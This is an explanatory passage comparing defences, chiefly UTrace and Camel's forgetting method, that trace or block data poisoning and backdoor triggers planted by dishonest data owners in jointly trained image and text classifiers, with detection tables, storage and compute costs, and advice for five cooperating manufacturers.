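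An earlier system, Camel, makes the model approximately forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the mistake goes away. If two owners have planted the same backdoor, the backdoor may still work after one owner's data is removed. UTrace avoids this weakness because a record's score does not depend on whether another owner has a copy of it.

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on images, text and malware, mostly with ten data owners. The table shows the share of dishonest owners that UTrace and Camel's forgetting method each flagged on CIFAR-10. The researchers set the thresholds so that each method should wrongly flag honest owners 0.1% of the time.

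| Attack and share of data poisoned | UTrace, one dishonest owner | UTrace, four | Forgetting, one | Forgetting, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels, 5% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| False labels on a group of similar images, 2% | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Correct labels, one target image, 1% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Correct labels, hidden trigger, 1% | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

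The forgetting method's perfect scores in the first row came with a false accusation rate of up to 2.5%, instead of the intended 0.1%. It also failed against attacks designed to evade it. When Rose and colleagues added random false labels to the triggered images, the method flagged 22% of single dishonest owners, while UTrace flagged 99.5%.

UTrace was better at ranking owners than at deciding whether to accuse anyone. In the third row's tests, a dishonest owner always ranked first, even when the threshold flagged nobody. The ranking is useful once the companies know that an attack happened, but some company also ranks first after an innocent mistake. If five honest companies trace 1,000 ordinary errors, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about five false accusations. A high score should lead to an inspection of that company's records before any lawsuit. Someone could also invent an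 error to incriminate a rival, so the companies need proof that the model gave the reported answer.

The tests also gave all the owners nearly the same mix of classes. With a less even mix, the only company that casts brake discs might well get the highest score whenever the model misjudges a disc, because nobody else has similar images. The CIFAR-10 attacks used at least 500 poisoned records, many more than the few dozen that can be enough for a backdoor.

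### What UTrace has to store

The companies must prepare for tracing during training. At each checkpoint, the MPC servers keep shares of the model and of a compressed gradient for every training record. UTrace compresses the gradients by using only those of the last layer or two and multiplying them by a random matrix, which reduced each one to 64 numbers in the CIFAR-10 tests. The multiplication approximately preserves the dot products needed for the cosines. The original images can then be deleted.

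With 100,000 images, 50 checkpoints and 8 bytes per number, the compressed gradients take 2.6 GB per server. For a network with 15 million weights, the saved models add 6 GB. Full gradients for every record would take about 600,000 GB.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle than storage. On CIFAR-10, preparing the gradients under MPC took 374 hours with honest-but-curious servers and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, with protection against a malicious server. That was about half as long as Camel needed. Tracing one mistake then took between 44 seconds and just under four minutes on a local network, and up to six hours over a simulated long-distance connection. The same calculation could run in far less time inside a TEE, if the companies were willing to trust one.

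### Choosing between them

| Method | What the other companies learn | Poison it works against | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening in a TEE | The agreed report, such as the number of flagged images per company | Whatever the screening tools can find | Before training |
| Checks on hidden values | Whether the records pass | Impossible values, but not plausible false labels | Before training |
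| SafeNet | The answer to each query | Anything from a few dishonest companies, as long as the honest models agree | At each prediction, before the answer comes out |
| UTrace | A score for each company | Mainly visible triggers and false labels, which it traces but does not remove | After someone notices a wrong answer |

If the five companies make similar castings and each can train a model, SafeNet is the best choice, because it doesn't depend on recognising the poison and the only images that have to leave a plant are the secret-shared validation images. If their products differ too much for a vote, they need a shared model. Training it in a TEE would let them screen the images first and save the gradients for tracing, with reasonable overhead. The companies should also agree in their contract who may inspect a company's images after a high flag count or a high UTrace score, since a company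 with something to hide is unlikely to accept an inspection later.
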